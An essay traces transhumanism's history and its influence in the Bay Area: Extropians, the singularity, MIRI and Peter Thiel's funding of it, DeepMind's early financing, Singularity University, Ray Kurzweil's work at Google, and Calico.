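# Transhumanism's influence in Silicon Valley and the AI industry

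## Transhumanism and how it took root in the San Francisco Bay Area

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to go beyond present human limits, including ageing and death. Transhumanists want much longer lives, greater intelligence, and control over their own bodies and minds. The biologist Julian Huxley titled a 1957 essay "Transhumanism", but the movement took its present meaning from a 1990 essay by Max More, an English philosopher then studying in Los Angeles. *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (More, 2013) compares it with humanism, which tries to improve people through education and culture. Transhumanists also want to change human biology, and to keep changing it until people become "posthuman", meaning free of disease, ageing and inevitable death, and far more capable of thought than anyone now alive.

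The two routes to that end require different sciences. One alters the human body with drugs, genetic engineering, implants or anti-ageing medicine. The other relies on machine minds, which people would build, merge with or move into. In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) reports that the two are nicknamed "carbon-based" and "silicon-based". An investor can share the whole goal but fund only one route, so it is hard to predict where the money will go from the label "transhumanist" alone.

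Transhumanists have also put much hope in two more specific proposals. One is cryonics, which means preserving dead people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher, made the case for it in 1962. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) explains in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, the argument is that chemical activity stops at low enough temperatures and medicine keeps improving, so a frozen body can be kept until doctors know how to repair both the freezing damage and whatever killed the patient. Two of the first cryonics organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw. Alcor, the best-known surviving organisation, has since adopted methods that reduce the damage from ice crystals, but nobody has yet revived a cryonically preserved person.

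Mind uploading is a proposal to copy a person's mind into a computer. In Bostrom's description, technicians would scan a brain in fine detail, perhaps slice by slice under microscopes. They would then reconstruct its network of neurons from the scan and run a model of the whole network on a powerful computer. The proposal depends on functionalism, the theory that a belief or a desire is defined by the part it plays in a mind, whatever the mind is made of. The philosopher John Searle, whom Farman cites, objected that more computing power is not the same as consciousness in a computer. Transhumanists disagree about whether the original person would survive the copying.

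### The singularity, step by step

The singularity is a predicted time when machines smarter than people make technological change too fast to foresee. The idea starts with engineers building a machine that outdoes them at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so the machine could design a better one, which would also be a better designer. The next round would go further and probably faster. After enough rounds, change would come too quickly for people to follow, and forecasts based on human experience would stop working.

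The British statistician I. J. Good published the core of this argument in 1965 and called the runaway process an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

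According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge first argued in print in 1983 that a technological singularity was coming. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA helped sponsor, Vinge described four ways it could happen: computers might become superhumanly intelligent on their own, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become so closely joined to computers that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He warned that human extinction was one possible outcome, and not necessarily the most frightening. He also thought no government could stop it, because every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that banning it would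 only let someone else get it first. Fisher and Severini point out that this belief creates some of the competition it describes, since people who think the machine is coming anyway want to be first.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor whom Google later hired, was far more optimistic than Vinge, who feared that humankind would lose its central place. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil argued that technological progress follows what he called the law of accelerating returns. Any single technology improves quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but a new one takes over and climbs more steeply, so overall progress stays exponential. He made two predictions that people often confuse. By 2029, he expected a computer to pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge conversing by text with a machine and a person could not tell which was which. He took that as the mark of human-level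 intelligence. He expected the singularity itself in 2045, when human and machine intelligence would have merged and the machine part would vastly exceed the human part.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a machine can keep improving its own design. This leads to runaway improvement only if each step doesn't make the next one too much harder to find. Vinge recognized this and described a possible future in which hardware stops improving because nobody manages to automate the design work. Bostrom considered the singularity probable at most, and noted that some transhumanists expected no sudden change.

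### How the ideas reached engineers

Nanotechnology was one early way transhumanist ideas reached the Bay Area. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler argued that machines the size of molecules could build almost anything, atom by atom. The same year, he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for such machines. Transhumanists saw these machines as the tool they had been missing, one small enough to repair the cells of a frozen body or to take a brain apart and record its structure.

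The Foresight Institute held its first conference in October 1989. The organisers had planned it for Stanford, but an earthquake ten days before the opening forced them to move it to a hotel in Palo Alto. The institute's retrospective, *1989*, lists 150 invited participants. Bill Joy, head of research and development at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, spoke there, as did a researcher from IBM's Almaden laboratory. Another speaker raised the prospect of radical life extension. This is the institute's own account of its success, though it draws on reports from the time. Attendance is also weak evidence of support for transhumanism. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, the sociologist James Hughes (2002) records that by 2001 a transhumanist campaign group was naming Joy among the enemies of new technology. Nanotechnology later attracted billions of dollars in research money, but Bostrom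 conceded that little of the work fitted what Drexler had in mind.

The other channel was Extropianism, a libertarian form of transhumanism that grew up in California from the late 1980s and was named after "extropy", a made-up opposite of entropy. In 1988, More and a fellow student who wrote as T. O. Morrow printed 50 copies of the first issue of *Extropy* magazine, according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000). An email list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. In *The Extropian Principles* (1996), More called for an unlimited lifespan, constant self-improvement, expansion into space and "spontaneous order", by which he meant free markets and no central control. He also wrote that humanity was evolving away from democracy, among other things, towards power shared among independent agents.

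The movement was at first centred outside Silicon Valley. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a profile of the group in the British newspaper *The Observer*, found the institute's office upstairs in More's apartment in Marina del Rey, on the Los Angeles coast. The institute had about 360 paying members and barely enough money to keep going, and another 500 people followed its email list. Its northern base was a house in Sunnyvale shared by three people, including Romana Machado, whose day job was fixing bugs in Apple's Newton handheld computer. The institute also held its first conference in Sunnyvale, in 1994 by most accounts (More later put it in 1995), where the roboticist Hans Moravec told the audience that robots would inevitably supersede people.

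The email list mattered more than the institute did. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* describes a later archive of about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. The movement was small, but its forum was busy, and some of the people who wrote there later became very influential.

In November 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 17, wrote unprompted to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. In the message, *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996) mentioned that he subscribed to the Extropians' list and complained that its members had talked about making contact but done nothing. Within days he proposed a standard letter to introduce outsiders to the singularity, arguing that the idea would spread faster than Extropian culture because it was smaller and easier to grasp. Finney (1996) quoted the proposal and replied to it in *Re: Extropian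 Form Letter*. Yudkowsky was right about how the idea would spread, and by the time the Extropy Institute closed in 2006, Kurzweil's book had brought the singularity to a general readership. Yudkowsky had meanwhile co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit devoted to AI that could improve itself.

Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson belonged to the same circle. In a September 1998 message, Finney (1998) quoted Hanson on an argument over Vinge's timing that also involved More and Bostrom. Bostrom later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), about AI far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field. Fisher and Severini say the book has hugely influenced how elites think about the dangers of AI.

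Hal Finney, who wrote both of those messages, worked on the early encryption program PGP and was the first person to receive a Bitcoin payment. Alcor froze his body in 2014. Giulio Prisco, a member since the 1990s, recalls in Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* that Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, who both proposed forms of electronic money before Bitcoin existed, also took part. Julian Assange, later of WikiLeaks, mostly read and occasionally wrote. Prisco is an enthusiast, and accounts of the first few years rest mostly on memory because the list was kept nearly secret and much of its early archive is lost. Some accounts also name Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as members. Goertzel names both as figures behind the movement, but that is weaker evidence of membership than a message from either of them would be.

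Press coverage drew more people to the movement. Prisco joined after reading about the Extropians in *Wired*, and Hughes thought that article greatly raised the group's profile. By the late 2000s, transhumanist speakers were giving talks at company offices. David Gelles, reporting on Silicon Valley's transhumanists for *The Futurist* in 2009, described a lunchtime talk at Brickhouse, a product-innovation division of Yahoo, in a passage preserved in Fight Aging!'s *Immortality 2.0*. Aubrey de Grey, an English biologist who campaigned against ageing, told 50 employees that many of them had a good chance of living to a thousand. Several took out notepads. De Grey came to the Bay Area every couple of months and often spoke at Yahoo and Google, although Gelles noted that his foundation had produced little usable research. Fourteen years earlier, McClellan had found the Extropians crammed into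 a Los Angeles living room. The audience had changed since then, but that doesn't show whether the talk affected what anyone at Yahoo did.

### Why there?

Explanations of why transhumanism took root in the Bay Area are interpretations, mostly from people who had a side in the argument over it. The simplest is that chip engineers had watched computing power double about every two years since the 1960s, so a forecast that extended the same curve to minds was less strange to them than to most people. In an early 2002 poll on the Extropian mailing list, the average respondent expected the next breakthrough that would radically reshape humanity's future to come in 2017.

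Politics probably helped. In the same poll, which Hughes reports, 56% called themselves libertarian or some kind of anarchist. Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, suspected that the singularity appealed to libertarians because nobody would have to organise to bring it about. Farman, a critic, sees strong anti-government individualism as the dominant tendency among Silicon Valley's transhumanists. New wealth may have helped too. Bostrom wondered whether the "irrational exuberance" of the dot-com boom had fed the movement. This is plausible, because a founder who is rich at thirty can afford to fund a risky project, has just seen one succeed, and has a strong reason to want a longer life.

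Transhumanism may have influenced Bay Area engineers less than this history suggests. Hughes begins his paper with a remark by Anders Sandberg, another regular on the list, that people attach transhumanism to whatever politics they already hold. Many European transhumanists had little liking for free-market anarchism, and More himself dropped "spontaneous order" from his principles in 2000. McClellan heard scientists in respectable American laboratories discussing the same ideas as the Extropians. If engineers took up transhumanism because they already believed in exponential progress and free markets, some of what looks like its influence was already there. Critics who use the acronym TESCREAL, which groups transhumanism and extropianism with five related movements, connect these beginnings much more directly to today's AI companies.

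### Three kinds of influence

Money and introductions are the easiest kinds of influence to trace, because there is usually a record of who paid for something or who met at a conference or on a mailing list. Influence on people's goals is harder to judge. A founder may have started a company to end ageing or build superintelligence, or may have adopted that language once it helped to raise money. A goal that someone wrote down before there was any profit in it is better evidence than one from a pitch to investors. Influence on products and decisions is the hardest to establish, because it requires showing that they would probably have gone differently without transhumanist ideas.

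The Extropians may well have hastened Bitcoin's creation, but it is hard to be confident that it depended on them. Their mailing list brought together people who had designed Bitcoin's forerunners, and many of them wanted money beyond the reach of governments. But nobody has established who invented Bitcoin under the name Satoshi Nakamoto, and Finney, Szabo and Dai all denied it. Bitcoin's central data structure goes back to a method that Stuart Haber and W. Scott Stornetta published in 1991, as DSHR's Blog (2019) points out, and a company had long been using their technique to time-stamp documents. Many of the people on the Extropians' list also knew one another as cypherpunks, activists for strong encryption who had their own mailing list.

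## Peter Thiel's money for AI and life extension

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, told *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025 that the company's staff went to a party in 1999 or 2000 where the hosts were selling cryonics. He compared it to a Tupperware party, but with contracts to freeze the whole body or just the head. The contracts couldn't be printed because the printer failed. A magazine profile quoted on the blog Balloon Juice gives a smaller version of the evening, in which Thiel and Max Levchin, another PayPal founder, heard a pitch for Alcor at a party in Palo Alto.

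In either version, Thiel came across transhumanism before he was rich, since he and his partners did not sell PayPal to eBay until 2002. This is some evidence that his interest was sincere, but it relies on a memory from a quarter of a century later, and his first recorded gift to the Singularity Institute dates from the winter of 2005–06.

### The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. MIRI says the founders wanted to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. They assumed that a mind far more intelligent than ours would also be more moral. Even so, Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes early tax forms that give the institute's purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for AI that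 is good for people.

Yudkowsky came to believe that making an AI friendly would be harder than he had thought. By his own account six years later, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), the change came in late 2002, when he looked again at AI designs he had proposed in 1997. He concluded that, if they had worked at all, they would have killed everyone. He had already accepted that someone would have to design an AI to be friendly, but he had never really believed that the attempt could fail. He now decided not to go ahead until he knew that it was safe. The institute changed its official purpose more slowly, adding the words "safe, stable" in 2007 and a reference to humanity's survival in 2010.

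Thiel's money arrived three years after the institute changed its aim, so it can't explain the change. The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the Bay Area in February 2005. That December it opened a fundraiser in which Thiel matched donations up to $100,000, and by February 2006 it had raised the full amount. He joined its board of advisers the same month. A commenter on a later review of the institute's finances suspected that it would never have won Thiel's support if it had stayed in Atlanta.

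Thiel's next gift appears to have been part of a $400,000 matching challenge that the institute announced in May 2007, though accounts often exaggerate its size. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) carried a notice that Thiel was backing the challenge, but the announcement, which Fight Aging! reproduced, refers to "matching fund donors" in the plural. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of the institute's tax filings, lists $125,000 from Thiel that year, only slightly more than the $123,000 from Robert Zahra, and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell.

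By 2010 the institute depended on him more heavily. In February 2011 its staff told Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, that it had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year. Thiel had given $250,000 of that, between a third and a half, according to the interview notes published as Karnofsky (2011). Thiel Foundation's *Form 990-PF* (2015), the foundation's tax return for 2014, lists another $250,000 gift that year. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, puts the foundation's total at $1,627,000. The four gifts described here add up to $725,000, so more than half of the total must have come at other times.

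*SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an early draft of the review of the institute's filings, argues that the institute could not have provided its services without Thiel's initial support. This seems right for the first few years. The institute did not have enough in reserve to cover a year's spending, and in 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, nearly as much as Thiel had given in 2007. Thiel's support mattered most before other rich donors took an interest, which they soon did. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to fund a $125,000 match in the winter of 2010–11 and has since given slightly more than Thiel's foundation. Open Philanthropy has given far more, almost $16 million, although it wrote when making a $500,000 grant that it had strong reservations about the institute's research.

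Some of the money went into publicity. The institute held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford in May 2006, in cooperation with Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, and ran one every year until 2012, when it sold the event to Singularity University. Entry was free for the first two years, and by 2010 the Summit was making a small profit. According to a 2007 news story reposted by Chess Daily News, Thiel was a principal backer and was using his wealth and fame to raise public awareness of what was at stake in AI. He told the reporter that the technology could serve an Orwellian state or make the world more accountable.

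The Summit brought together well-known scientists and investors, but Karnofsky told the institute's staff that few of the many impressive people who spoke there endorsed its mission. The Summit's most important result was probably a meeting that helped start an AI company.

### DeepMind

Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, knew people in the institute's circle long before he co-founded DeepMind. Around 2000 he worked for Ben Goertzel, who wrote about the Extropians in 2000 and became the institute's director of research in 2007. In 2008 the institute's Canadian affiliate gave Legg a $10,000 prize for his work on machine superintelligence.

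But Legg objected to Yudkowsky's plan to solve the safety problem before building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of mental work that people can do. In the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he argued that anyone working on safety without a concrete design for an AGI would probably miss important things. He also expected the safety problem to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that began with safety was unlikely to build one first. Another commenter replied that there was no point in getting there faster unless you knew that the result would be good. Legg set out to build an AGI two years later.

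By then he was at University College London, where he had met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had been a chess prodigy and run a video games company. They wanted to start a company to build AGI, and both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010. Hassabis hoped to meet Thiel, who had also been a strong young chess player. Hassabis has since said that he expected only about a minute of Thiel's attention and used it to talk about chess instead of the company. He suggested that much of the game's depth comes from the bishop and knight being worth about the same but moving so differently. Thiel was interested enough to invite him back to pitch the company.

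Thiel provided £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million. Some accounts give his share as $2.25 million, nearly the same amount at the exchange rate of the time, about $1.60 to the pound. Google bought the company in January 2014. News reports of the price range from $400 million to $650 million.

DeepMind had no obvious alternative to Thiel as a funder in 2010. It had no product and no plan to sell one soon, so a venture capitalist who judged it on expected sales had little reason to back it. Most academic researchers regarded AGI as a fringe goal, and the founders wanted to stay in London, far from the investors most likely to take such a risk.

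Still, 30% of that first round came from other investors. Tallinn, Elon Musk and Horizons Ventures, the investment firm of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, all invested before the sale to Google. Hassabis had already raised money for his games company. The shortage of money for AI also did not last. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and large technology companies were soon competing to hire the kind of researchers DeepMind employed.

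DeepMind would probably have existed without Thiel, but as a smaller company or a year or two later. Much of its appeal to Google came from a program it had in 2013 that taught itself to play Atari games. With a later start, it might not have had anything comparable to show.

It is harder to imagine the company's early history without the wider transhumanist network, to which Tallinn also belonged. The institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas, found none and became a donor. Without Tallinn's and Thiel's interest in the singularity, and without the Summit, Hassabis would have had to persuade investors who had never thought about AGI. But he and Legg already wanted to build AGI before they met Thiel, and Thiel's money helped them pursue that goal.

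This was an odd outcome for an institute that had concluded eight years earlier that building such a machine too soon could kill everyone. It wanted to draw attention to AI so that people would take the danger seriously, but it could not control what an investor in the audience did with the idea.

### Life extension

Thiel was also looking for people to fund in biology. *Tech Titans' Latest Project* (Cha, 2015) describes a dinner in 2004 at which he talked with scientists whose research others considered radical or even heretical. In September 2006 he pledged $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, Aubrey de Grey's anti-ageing charity. This was more than twice the total MIRI lists from Thiel's foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Entrepreneur Gives $3.5-Million for Anti-Aging Research* (2006) described the research as controversial and de Grey as eccentric.

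Thiel tried to persuade other wealthy donors to join him. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* reports his argument that anything singular that has never been done before will seem weird to people. By that reasoning, an odd reputation is no reason to reject a cause, but the argument doesn't help donors tell a neglected idea from a bad one.

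Thiel's foundation reported paying almost $8 million in grants on its 2014 tax return. The SENS Foundation, which had taken over de Grey's research, received $600,000, and Methuselah received $100,000. Together with the $250,000 for MIRI, these grants made up about 12% of the total. Newbigin House of Studies, a Christian institute in San Francisco, received $500,000, twice as much as MIRI. The return leaves out anything Thiel gave or invested personally, but the grants suggest that transhumanism wasn't his top priority.

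The foundation also funded the 20 Under 20 fellowships, which offered young people $100,000 over two years. The fellows that year included Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Christopher Olah, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Buterin has since given MIRI $5.4 million, more than three times as much as Thiel's foundation gave. Thiel can't take much credit for that donation, because Buterin was already working on Ethereum when he became a fellow and the programme was not looking for transhumanists.

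Another $1.6 million went to six young companies through Breakout Labs, the foundation's program for early-stage science. Most were ordinary biotechnology ventures, such as EpiBone, which grows replacement bone. Cortexyme, which received $350,000, came closest to life extension. It was developing a drug for Alzheimer's disease and suspected that a bacterium involved in gum disease was a cause. The drug failed in a large trial in 2021, and the company later abandoned it and changed its name.

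Thiel also invested in Unity Biotechnology, which worked on drugs to clear aged cells that have stopped dividing but do not die. The idea came directly from research on ageing and had worked in mice. Unity's drug for arthritis of the knee failed in 2020, and in 2025 the company laid off its staff and shut down. Most experimental drugs fail, so two disappointments are weak evidence about whether anyone can slow ageing. But after nearly twenty years, Thiel's spending has not produced a treatment that makes people live longer.

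Thiel affected de Grey's work more than he affected the science of ageing. Few other people would have pledged millions to that work in 2006. But from 2011 de Grey put about $13 million of an inheritance into SENS, so it would probably have continued on some scale without Thiel. Mainstream biologists were already using public money to study how animals age, and they did not promise that people would live to a thousand.

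Thiel also confirmed in a May 2023 interview that he has signed up to be frozen after death, nine years after *The Telegraph* reported that he had a contract with Alcor. Fortune (2023) reported that he called it an "ideological statement" and said, "I don’t necessarily expect it to work," though he thought it was the sort of thing people are supposed to try. He had told *The Telegraph* that he preferred to fight death, and the contract is good evidence of that attitude. But it costs a billionaire very little and is poor evidence that he expects to be revived.

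### Thiel's later views

Thiel's support for MIRI ended in 2015, according to Timelines, and he has since dismissed the people around it as Luddites. MIRI has moved far from its founding aim and now wants all AI development to stop until someone works out how to keep smarter-than-human machines from killing everyone. Thiel, meanwhile, has come to believe that technological progress outside computing has stagnated since the 1970s. In the Douthat interview, he blamed this partly on a culture of peace and safety (Heer 2025, *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity*). On that view, a group calling for a halt to AI development is part of the problem.

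The same interview is now best known for an exchange about whether humanity should survive. Douthat said that some people deeply involved in AI saw it as a way to transcend the mortal body, by creating a successor species or by merging mind and machine. He asked whether this was fantasy, hype or delusion, or something that worried Thiel. "Um, yeah," Thiel replied. Douthat said he thought Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel said "Uh", and Douthat remarked that he was hesitating. "Well, I don’t know," Thiel said, then began "I would" twice without finishing. Douthat called it a long hesitation, and Thiel answered that there were many questions implicit in this. Douthat then asked, "Should the human race survive?" Thiel said, "Yes," then added, "But I also would like us to radically solve these problems."

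Critics often quote only Thiel's hesitation. Heer quotes the whole exchange but still concludes that Thiel and other billionaires are sick of the human species, which Thiel's "yes" hardly supports. Alexander Stern, an equally hostile critic writing in Commonweal, reads the exchange more carefully. He argues that Thiel wanted people to overcome the human form and its physical limits, not for humanity to end. That is close to what transhumanists have always said, and it leaves open whether the resulting beings would still count as human. Thiel may have hesitated because he saw that problem or because the question made him uncomfortable, but the transcript doesn't show which.

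Thiel went on to argue that transhumanism does not go far enough, because it would change the body, whereas Christianity also asks people to transform the soul. He regretted that so few millennials hoped to live forever. He was less excited about AI than many of the people building it, and guessed that its effects would be on the scale of the internet in the late 1990s. He has also doubted that the people building AI are still transhumanists. If he is right, his own beliefs are a poor guide to theirs, even though he funded the start of one of the leading laboratories.

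His religious language has become more prominent since. In 2025 he warned that a world government might use fear of technology to take control, and he linked this to the biblical Antichrist. He explained the theory to the public in more detail in July 2026, according to Fortune's *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (2026). Twenty years earlier he funded research into the dangers of AI, but he now worries more about what governments might do in the name of preventing them.

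## Google, Ray Kurzweil and Singularity University

Google had far more money than Peter Thiel, and Larry Page, who founded it with Sergey Brin, was personally involved in several projects that transhumanists cared about. He spoke at the founding meeting of Singularity University, recruited Ray Kurzweil and backed a company that studies ageing. It is much harder to tell whether any of this changed what Google built. Page had wanted AI since at least 2000, when he told an interviewer that it would be the ultimate version of Google's search engine.

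### Singularity University

Peter Diamandis, who ran the X Prize Foundation and had founded several space companies, pitched Kurzweil a new kind of university over dinner after reading *The Singularity Is Near*, according to Singularity University's *Who founded Singularity?*. An exploratory meeting followed in November 2007. On 20 September 2008, a few dozen people met at NASA's Ames Research Center, about a mile from Google's headquarters, to found the university.

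The technology critic Nicholas Carr obtained a photograph of the group and listed the speakers on his blog, Rough Type. The speakers included Page, Kurzweil, Aubrey de Grey and the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, so transhumanists were well represented. The organisers asked everyone to keep quiet until the public launch. An IBM researcher wrote a short post about the day that soon disappeared from his website.

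When the founders announced the school publicly in February 2009, they said much less about going beyond human limits. Pae reported in *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems* that students would look for ways to overcome poverty, hunger and pandemics, and that Google was a sponsor. The main course lasted nine weeks and covered ten fields, which ranged from AI and nanotechnology to law and finance (NASA, 2009). Only one included human enhancement. NASA leased the school its premises and at first named the director of Ames, Pete Worden, as a founder. It later clarified that he had only hosted the meeting and that no NASA employee at Ames had a financial interest in the school.

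Singularity University resembled a summer school combined with a start-up competition. Students ended the course by designing projects that might help a billion people. The school was never an accredited university and could not award degrees, but about 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in the first class. The course cost $25,000, and the school also sold shorter programmes to executives. By 2012 its corporate partners included Google, Cisco, Nokia and Genentech.

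In December 2012 Singularity University bought the Singularity Summit from the Singularity Institute and announced that it was also acquiring the institute's brand and web address, singularity.org (Singularity University, 2012). The institute therefore needed a new name, and it explained the change as a way to avoid confusion between the two organisations (MIRI, 2013). The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) reports that most of the money from the Summit went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". The school, which sold optimism about technology to executives, thus helped to pay for research into how AI might go wrong.

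Singularity University became a for-profit benefit corporation, a type of company that must consider a social purpose as well as its owners' returns. From 2015, Google paid it $1.5 million a year so that students could take the summer course for free. In February 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that this funding had ended. Its investigation also reported allegations of sexual assault, embezzlement and discrimination.

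The chief executive, Rob Nail, disputed parts of the story in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (2018). He said that the school had decided to postpone and redesign the summer course months before Google cut its support, that 14 people lost their jobs because of that decision, and that Google was still paying for another of the school's programmes. On the misconduct, he replied that many of the accusations concerned a predecessor organisation and that outside audits had found its employment practices compliant. His reply addresses the company's policies but doesn't establish whether the individual incidents took place.

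Investors had put in $32 million shortly before the article appeared, in a round that Boeing helped lead. But in November 2019 Nail left and the company planned to cut about 60 jobs, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits* (2019). The company still operates in 2026, mainly selling executive courses, consulting and conferences, and local partners run summits under its name in other countries.

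The school does not appear to have changed any decision at Google. The $1.5 million a year was trivial for the company, which already employed leading AI researchers and sent some of them to teach there. Two of the school's better-known start-ups have little to do with transhumanism: Getaround lets people rent out their cars, and Matternet delivers goods by drone. Since buying the Singularity Summit, the school appears to have had less effect on AI than the summit had in 2010, when it put DeepMind's founders in touch with Thiel.

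### Kurzweil's work at Google

Eight days after the school announced that purchase, Kurzweil said he was joining Google. By his own account, he had shown Page the manuscript of his book *How to Create a Mind* earlier in 2012 and asked him to invest in a company based on it. Page persuaded him to do the work inside Google instead, where he would have the computers and data he needed. Kurzweil has said that Page gave him a one-sentence job description, to bring natural language understanding to Google. This meant getting computers to work with the meaning of a sentence as well as its keywords.

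Kurzweil was one of many directors of engineering at Google and had his own team, though the headline of AFP's *Famed futurist to direct engineering at Google* (2012) could suggest that he would run all of the company's engineering. Google's research director, Peter Norvig, told AFP that the company valued Kurzweil's "ambitious, long-term thinking" and his approach to problem-solving. Kurzweil's record supported that view, since he had built a machine that read printed text aloud to blind people. Google had practical reasons to hire him, whether or not Page was interested in the singularity.

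The team's best-known product was a version of Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails. Other Google teams had built the original system, launched in 2015, in which one neural network processed the message and a second generated a reply word by word. The version from Kurzweil's team converted each incoming message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then chose the closest matches from a large stock of replies that had been converted in advance. This method worked about as well and used much less computing, and Google brought it to Gmail in 2017. The team also made Talk to Books, an experimental search tool that looked for passages answering a question even if they shared no words with it.

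In his book, Kurzweil had argued that the brain's cortex is a hierarchy of pattern recognisers, in which each level combines what the level below has found. His team said this idea had inspired its language models. But the models were neural networks of a kind many researchers were using, and the most important advances came from elsewhere in the company.

Google Brain, the company's deep-learning group, began in 2011. In June 2012, six months before Kurzweil arrived, it reported a network that had learned to recognise cats from unlabelled YouTube images. Google hired Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students in 2013 and bought DeepMind in 2014. It moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016, and in 2017 eight of its researchers published the transformer, the design that today's large language models rely on. Kurzweil's team followed in 2018, using the transformer in its own sentence-reading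 software.

Without Kurzweil, then, Google's AI would probably look much the same. The company's leaders don't seem to give him a central place in its history either. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis told staff about new roles at Google DeepMind in the memo *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Pichai credited the engineers Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat with helping to drive the neural networks behind modern AI, but did not mention Kurzweil. This is only weak evidence, since Dean and Ghemawat were leaving and the memo was not about Kurzweil. But Pichai also repeated Hassabis's phrase that people are standing in the "foothills of the singularity". The word "singularity" has clearly become respectable at Google, though Hassabis had spoken at the Singularity Summit two years before Kurzweil joined the company.

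By 2024 Kurzweil's title was "Principal Researcher and AI Visionary", according to a speaker biography from MIT Technology Review. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026) lists him as a futurist, a researcher and an adviser to Subsense, a company developing links between brains and computers. It gives no Google title, but that doesn't establish that he has left the company.

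Kurzweil has kept to his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. PC Gamer repeated both when it covered a 2024 interview. In May 2026, Diamandis was still using the 2029 date to promote an event with him, in Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*. The 86% comes from Kurzweil's own grading of his earlier predictions. Still, 2029 no longer sounds eccentric at Google, where Hassabis told staff in the same memo that he felt AGI was close.

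Kurzweil's prediction about ageing has much less evidence behind it. Hopewell (2026) reports in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* that Kurzweil thinks ageing could stop being a one-way process within about a decade. He expects that each year of medical research will eventually add at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy. Nobody has yet shown that any treatment does this in people, and Google's own attempt to understand ageing illustrates how slow the work is.

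### Calico

On 18 September 2013, Google announced Calico, a company that would take on "the challenge of aging and associated diseases", according to a press release in Fierce Biotech's *Google announces Calico, a new company focused on health and well-being* (2013). Its chief executive was Arthur Levinson, the chairman of Apple and former head of the biotechnology company Genentech.

Fortune (2013) described Calico as the brainchild of Bill Maris, the managing partner of Google's venture capital arm. According to eWeek, Levinson traced it to discussions with Maris and Page. Walter's *Immortality, Inc* describes one of these discussions, after a dinner at Page's home. Brin was there too, and Levinson did not yet know that the others wanted him to run the company. Kurzweil had been at Google for nine months when it launched Calico, but Google did not put him in charge of any of it.

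The *New York Times* report on Calico's launch, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, began with Silicon Valley's "obsession with immortality". Calico (2026) states a more modest mission of understanding the biology that controls human ageing and using that knowledge to help people live longer and healthier lives. Most biologists who study ageing would describe their work similarly.

In 2014 Calico made an agreement with the drug company AbbVie worth up to $1.5 billion. The two renewed it in 2018 and 2021, and each company promised another $500 million both times. AbbVie's contribution, $1.75 billion according to Fierce Biotech's *AbbVie to end Calico collab after 11-year run, plans layoffs*, was 500 times what Thiel pledged to de Grey's charity in 2006.

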